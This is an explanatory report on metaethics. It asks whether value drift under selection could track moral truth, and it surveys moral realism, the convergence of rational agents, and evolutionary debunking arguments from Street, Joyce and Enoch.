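# Moral realism, convergence, and whether values changed by evolution could track moral truth

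## What do value drift, selection and moral truth mean here?

Value drift is change over time in what a population or lineage of agents ultimately cares about, whatever the cause. Whether such change could lead towards moral truth is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know. The question matters for understanding the past, because evolution and cultural history shaped the values people now hold, and for the far future, in which people, uploaded minds and AI systems may copy themselves and compete for a very long time. The answer depends largely on whether moral realism is correct. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes.

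In an invented case, nearly all the founders of a remote colony spend a tenth of what they produce on strangers outside it, who will never repay them. Children mostly copy their parents' values. A hundred generations later, hardly anyone gives or thinks they should. Has the colony become better, worse, or only different?

Asking the colonists won't settle it, because the founders would call the change a loss and their descendants would probably call it maturing. Anyone who looks back on real history is in the descendants' position. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, points out that people today are products of the process that led to modern Western values, so it is little surprise that they prefer those values to older ones. Readers of the blog Cold Takes made the same complaint, objecting that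 praise for the growing acceptance of homosexuality merely judges the past by today's standards.

If there is a fact about how much strangers matter, whether the change was an improvement or a loss depends on whether the descendants' values fit that fact better or worse than the founders' did. They might fit it better if, for example, the founders neglected stronger duties to their own children. If there is no such fact, the change is a loss by the founders' standards and a gain by the descendants', and it is unclear what a third standard would be.

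### Three causes of change

The story so far leaves out why giving declined, and the cause affects whether anyone should expect the decline to be an improvement.

Generosity could have declined by chance. Suppose that giving takes too little from a colonist to affect how many successors they leave. Children still copy their parents imperfectly, and a storm might happen to kill a cluster of generous families. In a small population, a run of such accidents can eliminate a trait. Biologists call this drift, but this report uses "random drift" because "value drift" covers changes with any cause.

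Selection could instead have caused the change. Some inherited or copied traits leave more successors than others, and the population changes as a result. Suppose 99 in 100 of the colony's founders are givers, one in 100 keeps everything, and each colonist leaves successors in proportion to the resources it keeps. If givers leave nine successors for every ten left by the same number of keepers, the ratio of givers to keepers shrinks by a tenth each generation. Keepers are in the majority by the 44th generation, and after a hundred generations only about one colonist in 380 still gives. The proportions change without anyone changing their mind, since every giver gives until death and raises children who also give.

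Selection can act on ideas as well as on families. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, sketches a model in which rich modern economies give people more status for saying things that sound good than for passing on their genes. In this model, hostility to gay people sounds bad but once helped to spread genes, so it declines as the rewards shift. The post describes the model as made up on the spot, and it is not evidence about why attitudes changed. But it shows how a change that most people now welcome could have a cause unrelated to whether the change is right.

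The remaining cause is deliberate revision for reasons. For example, a colonist might give less after being convinced by an argument that distance weakens a duty, or more after being convinced that it doesn't. Unlike storms or differences in birth rates, this process aims at truth, in the modest sense that the person revising asks whether a view is right and would drop it if they found it wasn't. Forethought draws a related distinction with a character named Alice. She might want to help the poor and happen to believe that this is best, yet carry on unchanged if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and so would change what she does if she learned this. Philosophers call the second motive a desire to do good *de dicto*, and deliberate revision needs something like it.

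People who aim at the moral truth may still fail to reach it. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start together will still be close after ten metres, but after a hundred miles small differences in heading will have put them far apart. It can also be hard to tell whether people changed a view through reflection or because of outside pressure. Forethought's example is polygamy in the Mormon Church. The US federal government pressed hard against it, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation prohibiting it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A believer today may hold that view sincerely and defend it with reasons, even though federal pressure did much to bring it about.

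Random drift or selection might reach moral truth without aiming at it, since unguided processes do hit narrow targets. Very few genomes code for working wings, as Forethought notes, yet flight evolved more than once. But the physics of flight directly affected which animals left offspring, because those with badly shaped wings fell, starved or were eaten. Moral truth would need a comparable connection to copying or survival. Random variation would then produce new values, and selection would keep the truer ones. Without that connection, a population might still reach the truth by luck, but nothing would keep it there.

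### How each view reads "cruelty is wrong"

Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is any moral truth for values to track. Realists, as Sayre-McCord (2013) describes them in *Realism, Moral*, hold that a person who judges that cruelty is wrong is purporting to report a fact, and that there are such facts to report. Stricter realists add that these facts are stance-independent, meaning they don't depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates stance-independence with a diamond, which would still consist of carbon if everyone thought otherwise, although its price would change if everyone came to value it differently. Strict realists think the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's composition. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares rightness to the safety of bombs, since people can't bring about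 either one just by agreeing that it exists.

Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists hold that they are natural facts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes as the kind that scientific methods can tell us about. A common simplified version identifies goodness with pleasure. Someone who accepted it might take "cruelty is wrong" to mean, roughly, that cruelty causes more suffering than the alternatives would.

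Non-naturalists agree that the sentence is true and that opinion doesn't make it so. But they think wrongness is neither identical with nor reducible to any natural property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* explains. On their view, suffering may be what makes cruelty wrong, but being wrong is something more than causing suffering. This matters for selection because a natural fact such as suffering clearly has effects in the world, but it is much less clear how a non-natural fact could influence who survives.

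Anti-realists reject stance-independent moral truth in several ways:

- Error theorists think that "cruelty is wrong" does try to state a fact, and fails, because nothing in the world has the property of being wrong. Their attitude to moral claims resembles an atheist's attitude to claims about God. They don't conclude that cruelty is permissible, since permissibility would be a moral property too.
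- Expressivists, or non-cognitivists in the older and broader term, think that the sentence voices an attitude and doesn't describe anything. A. J. Ayer's version comes close to uttering the word "cruelty" in a tone of disapproval. Quasi-realists, a later group, try to earn the right to say that "cruelty is wrong" is true, or even a fact, without adding moral properties to their picture of the world.
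- Subjectivists take the speaker to be reporting an attitude: "I disapprove of cruelty". The sentence is then true whenever the speaker does disapprove.
- Constructivists hold that the sentence is true if a rule against cruelty follows from some specified standpoint, such as that of an impartial observer, a group of rational contractors, or the speaker's own values once they are consistent and well informed. Constructivism counts as anti-realism where the standpoint rests on agents' attitudes. Constitutivists derive norms from what it is to be an agent at all, and philosophers disagree about where to place them.

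Philosophers don't all use these labels in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines realists as people who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of the claims are true. It does not require those facts to be independent of human thought. By that definition, a subjectivist who takes "cruelty is wrong" to mean "I disapprove of cruelty" is a weak kind of realist, because that claim reports a fact and is often true. The encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism calls the weak position "minimal" realism and the stance-independent one "robust" realism, and credits the distinction to the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Rosen came to doubt that anyone can say exactly what objectivity means in these debates, and the borderline cases give his doubt some support.

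In this report, "moral realism" means the robust view, and subjectivism counts as anti-realist. This distinction is useful for the question about drift because robust realism allows a whole population to be wrong about morality and to become less wrong. If "giving to strangers is a duty" only reports the speaker's approval, then the founders spoke truly when they said it and their descendants speak truly when they deny it, so the colony has neither made a mistake nor discovered anything. According to the entry on anti-realism, relativist views of this sort allow at most for progress from the speaker's current point of view, which the speaker's past self would see as decline.

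A realist can consistently think that different groups have different duties as a matter of fact, although many people treat relativism as the opposite of realism. The colony's descendants might then owe strangers less than the founders did because their circumstances differ, and both generations could be right about their own duties. So even if realism is true, a difference in values between two generations doesn't by itself prove that one of them is wrong.

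### The simple argument

According to one argument, value drift can be progress only if moral realism is true. If realism is true, people's present values may be mistaken, and drift could correct them. If it is false, there is nothing for values to be mistaken about, so the only standard left is the values people have now, and any departure from them is a loss.

Both halves have defenders, or at least sympathisers. The LessWrong post concludes from its toy model that quasi-realists should not defer to the moral judgement of future societies, since the ideas that flourish there will be the ones that selection favoured. A contributor to another forum discussion, *for the past in some ways we are moral degenerates*, accepts that if some form of anti-realism is true, people have degenerated in one respect, because they now give less weight to community and extended family, which earlier generations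 probably valued for their own sake. The same comment observes that, on that assumption, slavery was a kind of terminal value too. This is awkward for the pessimistic half, because someone who counts the decline of the extended family as a loss on the grounds that people once valued it for itself will have to say something similar about abolition, or explain why only some past values count.

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of its longer essay, gives the pessimists some support by noting that ethics has many "free parameters". Even hedonists, who agree that only pleasant experience matters, have to decide exactly which sort of experience is best. If no truth fixes the answer, there is little reason to think that people who reflect in different ways will reach the same one.

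The optimistic half is weaker than it sounds, because "may be progress" commits nobody to much. Random drift may be progress too, in the way that a guess may be correct. To have grounds for expecting drift to lead towards the truth, an optimist needs four further things to hold together:

1. There is a moral truth about the matters on which values are changing.
2. Agents can find it.
3. Selection does not remove the agents who find it.
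4. The agents who find it act on it.

Realism provides only the first of these, and it may even make the second harder to secure. If moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about them, and the entry on anti-realism concludes that the wish for objective moral facts is in tension with the wish for guaranteed access to them. Evolution strengthens this worry. In her "Darwinian dilemma" (2006), Sharon Street asks realists how values shaped by selection could match such facts except by coincidence.

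The colony shows how the third link can fail. Even if the founders were right about strangers and knew it, the ratio of givers to keepers still fell by a tenth in every generation. Forethought lists this among the obstacles to a good future, saying that evolutionary dynamics rather than deliberate choice might steer events, or that false ideas might win because they spread well.

For the fourth link, Forethought asks for convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational". It includes "motivational" because people could work out what is best and still not be motivated to pursue it.

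The third and fourth links are also in tension. A colonist who knows that strangers matter but gives them nothing leaves as many successors as any other colonist who keeps everything. Selection therefore removes only the colonists who act on that knowledge by giving away a tenth of their resources. For drift to carry a population towards moral truth and keep it there, acting rightly would have to bring enough benefit to make up for the resources given away, or the colonists would need some arrangement that stops generosity from reducing their number of successors.

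## Does moral realism imply that rational agents would converge?

People who believe in moral truths often expect careful, well-informed agents to end up agreeing about them. If that expectation were sound, realism would offer more than the bare existence of moral truth. It would also secure another condition that optimism about value drift depends on, namely that agents can find the truth. The reasoning has three premises:

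1. There are moral truths.
2. Rational, informed agents can know them.
3. Agents who know them agree about them.

The last premise holds because nobody can know something false, so two agents who both know whether they owe strangers help must give the same answer. The first premise is just realism. The argument therefore depends on the remaining premise, "rational, informed agents can know them", which has to mean that agents who reason well reach the truth from wherever they start. Realism doesn't include that claim. McGrath, in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that realists have to accept only trivial claims about convergence. For instance, agents who believed every truth and no falsehood would trivially agree about cruelty, just as they would agree about the number of stars in the galaxy.

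### Cases that break the second premise

Some moral truths might be unknowable. Suppose the colony's founders owed strangers exactly 11 per cent of what they produced, not the tenth they gave. No experiment would reveal this, and perhaps no argument would either, so two reasoners who made no mistakes could disagree about it for ever. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, treats the claim that moral truths can be known as an optional addition to realism, though one that most realists accept. He also grants that one endless dispute, such as whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of one's salary to charity, would not undermine realism.

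Other agents might have no moral opinions. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents, because their desires and beliefs about means explain what they do. But they can't think that they would be open to criticism for failing to do what they have reason to do. These animals don't threaten realism, but a harder case is a being as clever as any human that plans superbly and has never wondered what it ought to do. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being would be fully rational. If it would be, then some rational agents could have no moral beliefs that could converge with anyone's.

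A rational agent might also reason its way further from the truth. Moral philosophers often test their views by seeking reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose that strangers matter as much as neighbours, and that a colonist considers ten cases in which a stranger has more at stake than a neighbour. She sides with the neighbour in seven and with the stranger in three. The principle that only neighbours count fits seven of her judgements, and the principle that everyone counts equally fits three. If she changes as few judgements as possible, she adopts the first principle and gives up her three correct judgements, which makes her views more coherent but wrong in all ten cases.

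Real reflection is less mechanical, and she might hold the three correct judgements much more firmly than the other seven. But then the result depends on how confident she was at the start. Smith calls this the garbage-in, garbage-out problem, and because of it he concluded that his own best-known argument had failed.

### Smith and Parfit on why convergence matters

Smith made that argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He proposed that something is desirable if people would want it once their desires were beyond reasoned criticism. Such people would have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They would imagine the options vividly, and their desires would form a coherent and unified set.

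Two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things, in which case what is desirable would vary from person to person. Smith wanted to avoid that relativism, so he added that everyone who met the conditions would have to converge on the same desires. The requirement covers every possible agent, because actual people could agree by accident. Everyone alive might happen to want only pleasure, while everyone in another possible world agreed on something else.

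This view is a borderline case under the strict definition of moral realism. It makes moral facts depend on desires, though on the desires that every ideal agent would share rather than anyone's actual desires.

Derek Parfit connected convergence with moral knowledge instead. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If even these people would disagree deeply, he thought, it would be hard to maintain that anyone can recognise normative truths by intuition. Smith, by contrast, held in 1994 that a failure of convergence would mean that nobody has any normative reasons.

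### Sobel's objections and the coherent Caligula

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds it hard to take seriously the consequence that a person would have no reason to avoid pain merely because some other rational agent wanted different things. Smith argued that without convergence, people who debate reasons would be talking past one another. Sobel answers that two people can argue about what Ann has reason to do even if the answer depends on Ann's desires, just as they can argue about what red wine does to Ann's body.

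Smith had a good reply to the objection that differences of taste are counterexamples to convergence. If one person likes chocolate ice cream and another likes vanilla, reasoning won't change that. Smith treated each preference as part of that person's circumstances, so both can agree that anyone who prefers chocolate has a reason to choose it.

Sobel admires the move but thinks it fails for ideals, a category he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be cruel. Full convergence would therefore require rational agents to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share the ideals. These include personal ideals, such as always dressing fashionably, that their holders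 don't think everyone must share.

Gibbard also imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs, imagines his victims' pain in full detail, and picks effective means. His desires all serve one aim, so they are about as unified as desires can be. Smith's 1994 conditions don't exclude him unless they implicitly rule out valuing torture. If they do, rational agents would converge, but only because anyone who reached a different conclusion wouldn't count as rational. Sobel notes that Smith could have defined rationality this way, but that his theory was interesting because he didn't.

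Smith's requirement covers every possible agent, so a single hypothetical Caligula is enough to defeat it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes the same point about unanimity, using the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal.

Caligula is less of a problem for a realist who doesn't define moral truth in terms of desires. He could be mistaken about cruelty the way people are mistaken about history. Or, if moral belief can fail to motivate, he could correctly believe that cruelty is wrong and want it anyway. In that case his beliefs would converge with everyone else's, though his desires wouldn't.

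By 2024 Smith had concluded that his attempt to show that ideal reasoners converge had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds satisfying grounds to reject them and reaches a stable equilibrium. Smith can't settle whether either is an ideal reasoner by asking whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was his evidence that there are any facts about what is desirable.

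Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent reliably does what it has reason to do, and its own later desires or other agents could prevent this. He concludes that an ideal agent must want everyone to have the capacities to learn and to satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with them. Caligula lacks these desires, so he falls short of the ideal. This gives Smith a criticism of Caligula that doesn't start from moral premises, but Caligula could accept it, and it is unclear why it should trouble him.

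### Does lasting disagreement refute realism?

Many philosophers reason that if there are fundamental moral disagreements, moral realism is false. Hassan calls this claim the Convergence Thesis. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, willing to adjust their views to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts.

This is the contrapositive of the inference from realism to convergence, so the same counterexamples apply. The colonist with seven bad judgements could meet all these conditions and disagree forever with someone who started from better ones, and there would still be a fact about which of them was right. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a similar view, called "divergentism", which accepts that moral disagreements can survive ideal conditions but rejects relativism.

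Hassan lists some realists among the philosophers who accept the Convergence Thesis. These realists have to explain away apparent moral disagreements, for example by arguing that the two sides share moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* replies that this requires an agreement on values that doesn't exist.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) examines the arguments from disagreement one by one. He defends a strong non-naturalist realism, so his verdict isn't neutral, but readers can check each step of his reasoning. The crudest argument is that the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and people today think it wrong, so there is no truth of the matter. Enoch points out that this shows at most that there is no truth everyone has always accepted. Adding the premise that neither side is mistaken would make the argument valid, but only someone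 who already rejected realism would accept that premise.

A better argument is that moral disagreement is so deep and widespread that we can best explain it by supposing that moral opinions reflect ways of life rather than an independent reality. Enoch treats this as a challenge that realists have to answer, not a refutation. He concludes that disagreement in itself carries almost no weight against realism.

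He is probably right about the truth of realism, but disagreement still matters for whether anyone can find moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* cites the disputes between utilitarians and Kantians and between egalitarians and libertarians, while noting that philosophers dispute how deep these go. If such well-trained people remain divided, a bystander has some reason to doubt that their methods reliably lead to moral truth. This doubt doesn't refute realism, but it weakens the hope that drifting values will end up in the right place.

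### Agreement without moral truth

Agreement is weak evidence too, since people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Hassan cites a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. People gave very different answers on their own, but their answers became more similar when they had to describe the apparent movement to a group.

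Hassan lists other causes of moral convergence. A community may settle on shared moral rules the way a football team chooses a kit colour, needing one but not much caring which. Rulers have taxed or punished dissenters until later generations sincerely held the official view. The worldwide spread of the same phones and brands of trainers also suggests that convergence in moral taste needn't come from argument. Sobel makes a related complaint that much of the consensus in the history of moral debate came from arguments addressed to people who were badly placed to object. The same question about causes arises for historical agreement on liberal values.

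Michael Huemer, one of the philosophers Hassan criticizes, replies to anti-realists that if disagreement would count against realism, agreement must count for it. Hassan denies this symmetry, but probability theory supports Huemer on the direction of the evidence, because if one outcome would lower a reasonable person's confidence in a hypothesis, the opposite outcome must raise it.

The two effects can differ greatly in size, however. Suppose someone gives realism even odds and thinks agreement is 95 per cent likely if realism is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false, because conformity would usually produce it anyway. Disagreement would then cut their confidence in realism from 50 to 20 per cent, while agreement would raise it only to about 54. So Hassan is right on the practical point that agreement is weak evidence for realism until we rule out its other causes.

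Either realism or convergence could therefore hold without the other. Suppose two colonies lose contact for a hundred generations, then meet and compare their views about strangers.

| | Rational agents converge | Rational agents do not converge |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism is true** | There is a duty to help strangers. One colony began by caring only about kin and the other only about fellow believers. Each found that it couldn't justify the line it had drawn, and both now accept the duty. | There is a duty to help strangers. One colony reasoned from generous convictions and accepted it. The other reasoned just as carefully from the conviction that outsiders are enemies, and rejected it. The second colony is wrong, and more reflection only makes it surer. |
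| **Moral realism is false** | There is no fact about what anyone owes strangers. Both colonies depended on passing traders, who stopped calling wherever people cheated them. Both now sincerely believe that cheating strangers is wrong. | There is no fact about what anyone owes strangers. One colony prizes generosity and the other self-reliance. Each is consistent and knows everything the other knows. They still differ, and neither has made a mistake. |

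When the colonies meet, they can see whether they agree, but not directly whether realism is true. If they agree, they can at least ask why. If a view would disappear as soon as the traders stopped punishing cheats, that punishment probably explains the view better than any moral fact does.

If they disagree, they may also mean different things by "duty". *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how speakers who would never converge still refer to the same property. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment raises this difficulty.

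### What would play the part of proof?

Mathematics makes it seem natural that people would converge on the truth. Two people who have never met can each prove that there is no largest prime number, then check each other's proofs line by line. Anyone who rejects a proof has to find the faulty line. Parfit wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was too young for anyone to predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics does.

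A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), uses the parallel to defend Smith. It supposes that a priori truths, which people can know without observation, are whatever everyone would come to believe after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. Replacing "a priori belief" with "desire" and "a priori true" with "valuable" gives more or less Smith's account of value. The post concludes that there is as much reason to expect convergence in desires as in a priori beliefs.

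But mathematicians agree about prime numbers because they can check proofs, not because they have all reached reflective equilibrium. They use something closer to reflective equilibrium to choose axioms, and they agree less about those. Some have rejected the axiom of choice, for example, and constructive mathematicians don't accept every form of proof by contradiction. Even then, both sides can usually agree about what follows from which axioms.

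Ethics also has this kind of conditional agreement. A utilitarian and a contractualist can work out what each other's principles imply, and either can point out an inconsistency in the other's view. But they have no shared way to settle which principles to start from. Hassan, drawing on the error theorist J. L. Mackie, observes that scientists who disagree usually agree about what evidence would settle the matter. Moral thinkers use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to empathy, but they don't agree on how much these prove. Caligula's claims are consistent, so an argument that works by exposing inconsistency fails against him.

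### How much convergence, and from where?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests asking how far normative beliefs converge or diverge as people understand the world better, instead of asking whether moral realism is true. Better understanding here means better concepts, as when chemists gave up phlogiston for oxidation. People whose values rest on an abandoned concept have to restate those values, which can bring their views closer together or drive them apart.

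In one of his examples, an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's, both come to accept Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but the egoist no longer has a single future self to care about, and may reasonably start to care about people who are partly her.

In another example, two people who reject coercion both come to think of a mind as made up of parts that want different things. One decides that forcing oneself to act through guilt is coercion too, while the other applies the rule only to the treatment of other people. They agreed at first, and came to disagree as their understanding improved.

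Ngo calls the convergent end of this range moral realism and the divergent end anti-realism. Those labels don't fit the stance-independent definition, since by his usage the colonies that depended on traders would count as evidence for realism even if there were no moral facts. His question is still useful, partly because people can start to answer it by working out how their own values would change if they accepted a new claim.

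It does depend on what counts as a reasonable restatement, because anyone could refuse to change by pretending that the old concepts still worked. Ngo treats rationality in the same way, asking whether different standards of it converge as understanding improves. He is more hopeful about rationality than about morality, because mathematical results show that agents with certain inconsistent preferences will accept bets that guarantee them a loss. These results may be the nearest thing to proof in this area, but they limit only how an agent pursues its aims, so Caligula could avoid all such bets without changing his.

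Ngo was most impressed by functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. A selfish agent who reasons this way can act much like an altruist, so their conduct converges even though the selfish agent may still care about nobody else.

Ngo thinks it is more useful to ask how wide the range of starting commitments is from which agents would converge. Human agreements and disagreements are evidence about only a small part of this range, because all humans share an evolutionary history that shaped their starting intuitions.

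## Does our evolutionary origin undermine moral knowledge?

Our shared evolutionary history helps explain why humans agree in their moral beliefs as much as they do, but it may also give us a reason to doubt those beliefs. An evolutionary debunking argument holds that moral beliefs lack justification because selection shaped them for reasons that had nothing to do with their truth. The most discussed version is a dilemma that Street (2006) poses in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* for anyone who thinks that some values hold independently of all our attitudes. Her target is wider than morality and includes claims about what is good for a person and what anyone has reason to do. She regards the evolutionary details as speculative and asks what would follow if they were roughly right.

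### How selection shaped what people value

A creature that saw kinship as a reason to feed its young would leave more descendants than one that saw it as a reason to attack them. Street therefore expects selection to have strongly influenced what our ancestors valued over a very long time. The values people now hold seem to support this. Across cultures and periods, people judge that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. Street also lists the reverse of each judgement, such as the view that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it. If those views had been the common ones, they would have been strong evidence against her premise.

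Biologists can explain why common moral views spread. Relatives share genes, so a tendency to help them can spread even when it leaves the helper worse off. Returning favours is beneficial when the same individuals keep meeting. Chimpanzees seem inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food, which suggests that the tendency to return favours is older than human reflection.

Street thinks our ancestors inherited unreflective pulls towards certain responses, like the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, rather than moral opinions. Whether someone accepts that they ought to repay a kindness probably depends mostly on culture and upbringing. People later put the inherited pulls into words, endorsing some and rejecting others, but with very different pulls they would have ended up with very different moral views. Male lions, for example, kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the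 mothers mate with them soon afterwards. Street suggests that if humans had evolved like that, their considered views about killing infants would have differed too.

### Drifting to Bermuda

Realists hold that moral truth doesn't depend on these attitudes, so they have to explain how it relates to the process that produced them. They could say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat would land there only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go.

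Luck becomes a worse explanation as the number of questions grows. As a crude illustration, a process that guessed at random on ten independent yes-or-no moral questions would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries, and at least eight right about once in 18. Real moral questions often have many more than two possible answers. Street concludes that a realist who denies any relation between evolutionary pressures and moral truth must accept that most of our value judgements are probably false, which she finds far-fetched.

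One reply is that reflection might correct for evolution's influence on our values, as a compass helps a sailor correct for the tide. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she objects that people can only test value judgements against other value judgements. If selection distorted the whole set, it distorted the ones they use for testing too. The colonist who gave up three correct judgements to fit her seven wrong ones had this problem. A compass helps a sailor because it responds to something other than the tide, and Street thinks people have no such independent check on their values.

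### Why parents care for their children

The realist could instead say that selection and moral truth are related. Street thinks this is more plausible, since people believe that many of the judgements selection favoured are true, and so large an overlap needs explaining. The natural explanation is the "tracking account", on which grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so selection spread the ability. Street prefers what she calls the "adaptive link account". Like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, certain judgements spread because they linked circumstances to responses that helped our ancestors leave more descendants, whether or not the judgements were true.

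The tracking account and the adaptive link account give different explanations of the widespread judgement that parents should look after their children. On the tracking account, parents really have this duty, some of our ancestors perceived it, and perceiving it helped them to reproduce. On the adaptive link account, ancestors who judged that they should look after their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived to have children.

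Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler. Both accounts need judging to lead to feeding, and feeding to lead to survival. The tracking account adds a moral fact before the judging, and leaving that fact out doesn't change what anyone would expect to observe.

She also finds the tracking account obscure. Noticing predators helped creatures avoid being eaten, but it is less clear how perceiving a duty would help, beyond making parents do what the adaptive link account already describes. Non-natural facts cannot physically harm anyone. Knowing truths is not always useful either. Most animals have no use for detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organs needed to detect them would use energy.

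Finally, Street thinks the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. It explains why people favour their own children and why they tend to treat outsiders worse than their own group, since outsiders were less likely to be relatives or to return a favour. Anyone who thinks this bias is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a moral truth. The adaptive link account also explains why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, because screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful to our ancestors. On the tracking account, the only explanation is that the judgement is false.

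In his lecture notes *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), the philosopher Selim Berker finds gaps in the adaptive link account. The account works only if judging that one should do something brings a fairly strong motivation to do it, but some judgements, such as "I'm permitted but not required to do this", bring no obvious motivation. It also doesn't explain why our ancestors formed judgements at all, when the bare urge to feed their children would have been enough. These gaps complicate the evolutionary story without strengthening the tracking account.

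Berker makes a stronger criticism when he points out that Street uses "tracking" in two senses. In the broad sense, selection tracked the truth if it tended to push our judgements towards it. In the narrow sense, it must also have done so because making true judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Her objections count against the narrow claim, and a realist might hold the broad one without it.

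Street's solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable depends on what people value once they have made their attitudes consistent, it is no coincidence that evolved attitudes and evaluative truth overlap. Naturalists keep realism and identify moral facts with natural facts that could affect survival, but Street thinks the dilemma returns when they have to say which natural facts are the moral ones.

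### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce reached a related conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) using a thought experiment, which Sinclair examines in detail in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In it, someone believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that another person once slipped them a pill that produces exactly this belief. Joyce thinks they should stop trusting the belief.

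Learning about the pill removes the person's justification, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, and a history book could restore the justification. Likewise, the argument can't show that moral beliefs are false. Joyce doesn't think selection implanted particular moral opinions, so he adds a second pill that supplies the concept of Napoleon and lets random triggers determine what the person believes about him. He thinks those beliefs would be just as doubtful. Similarly, if selection gave humans the capacity for moral judgement because it helped them cooperate, and culture filled in the content without regard to moral truth, moral beliefs would lack justification even though nobody inherited them.

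Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of a debunking argument. If some process explains why a person holds a belief, and that process doesn't track the truth of the matter, then the person isn't justified in holding the belief. This doesn't give them a reason to adopt the opposite belief, just as learning that a coin toss produced their opinion wouldn't give them a reason to hold the contrary one.

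Kahane adds that the evolutionary argument only threatens people who believe in attitude-independent values, because otherwise there are no independent truths that evolution could have led us to miss. Joyce thinks ordinary moral talk does claim such independence, so he accepts scepticism about morality and suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. Street thinks scepticism about all value is so implausible that a theory leading to it, as she thinks realism does, is less credible.

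Sinclair doubts that evolution works like the pill, which would have produced the same belief whoever had won at Waterloo. Suppose he judges it wrong for Jones to torture someone, partly because evolution gave him a capacity for moral judgement and partly because the torture causes agony. If the agony is what makes the torture wrong, then an act that wasn't wrong in this way wouldn't have caused the agony, and Sinclair wouldn't have judged it wrong. His judgement would therefore vary with the moral truth, even though no moral fact helps explain how he came to make it.

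This reply assumes that causing unwanted agony makes an act wrong. Sinclair thinks he may assume this because the burden is on the debunker to show that moral judgements are insensitive to the truth. The most popular defences of realism rely on similar assumptions.

### Third factors

A third-factor explanation holds that moral beliefs and moral truths agree because something else accounts for both, not because either produces the other. Two clocks can likewise agree because someone set them both correctly, without one controlling the other.

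Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, uses this idea to explain how our normative beliefs could correlate with independent normative truths. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), he needs it because people usually explain a correlation between two sets of facts by saying that one causes or constitutes the other, and a strong non-naturalist can't say either. Enoch's third factor is survival, or whatever else evolution can loosely be said to aim at, which he takes to be at least somewhat good. Selection inclined our ancestors to approve of things that promote survival. Because survival is good, many of those things are good too, so the approval is often correct.

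This greatly reduces the coincidence. If all ten answers in the earlier illustration followed from whether survival is good, the realist would have one match to explain instead of ten. Street objects that the realist assumes that one match, and she calls such explanations trivially question-begging. The person who took the pill could similarly argue that the pill was reliable because Napoleon did lose at Waterloo.

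Another difficulty is that Enoch claims only that survival is "at least somewhat good." This doesn't settle how much survival matters compared with honesty or the suffering of strangers, and moral disputes are often about such comparisons.

Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental faculties. On his view, beings with faculties like ours have rights, and the same faculties lead them to believe that they do. If so, no being that forms the belief in this way could be wrong. This explains more precisely than Enoch's account why a particular belief would be true, but someone who doubts that rights exist has no reason to accept the link between faculties and rights.

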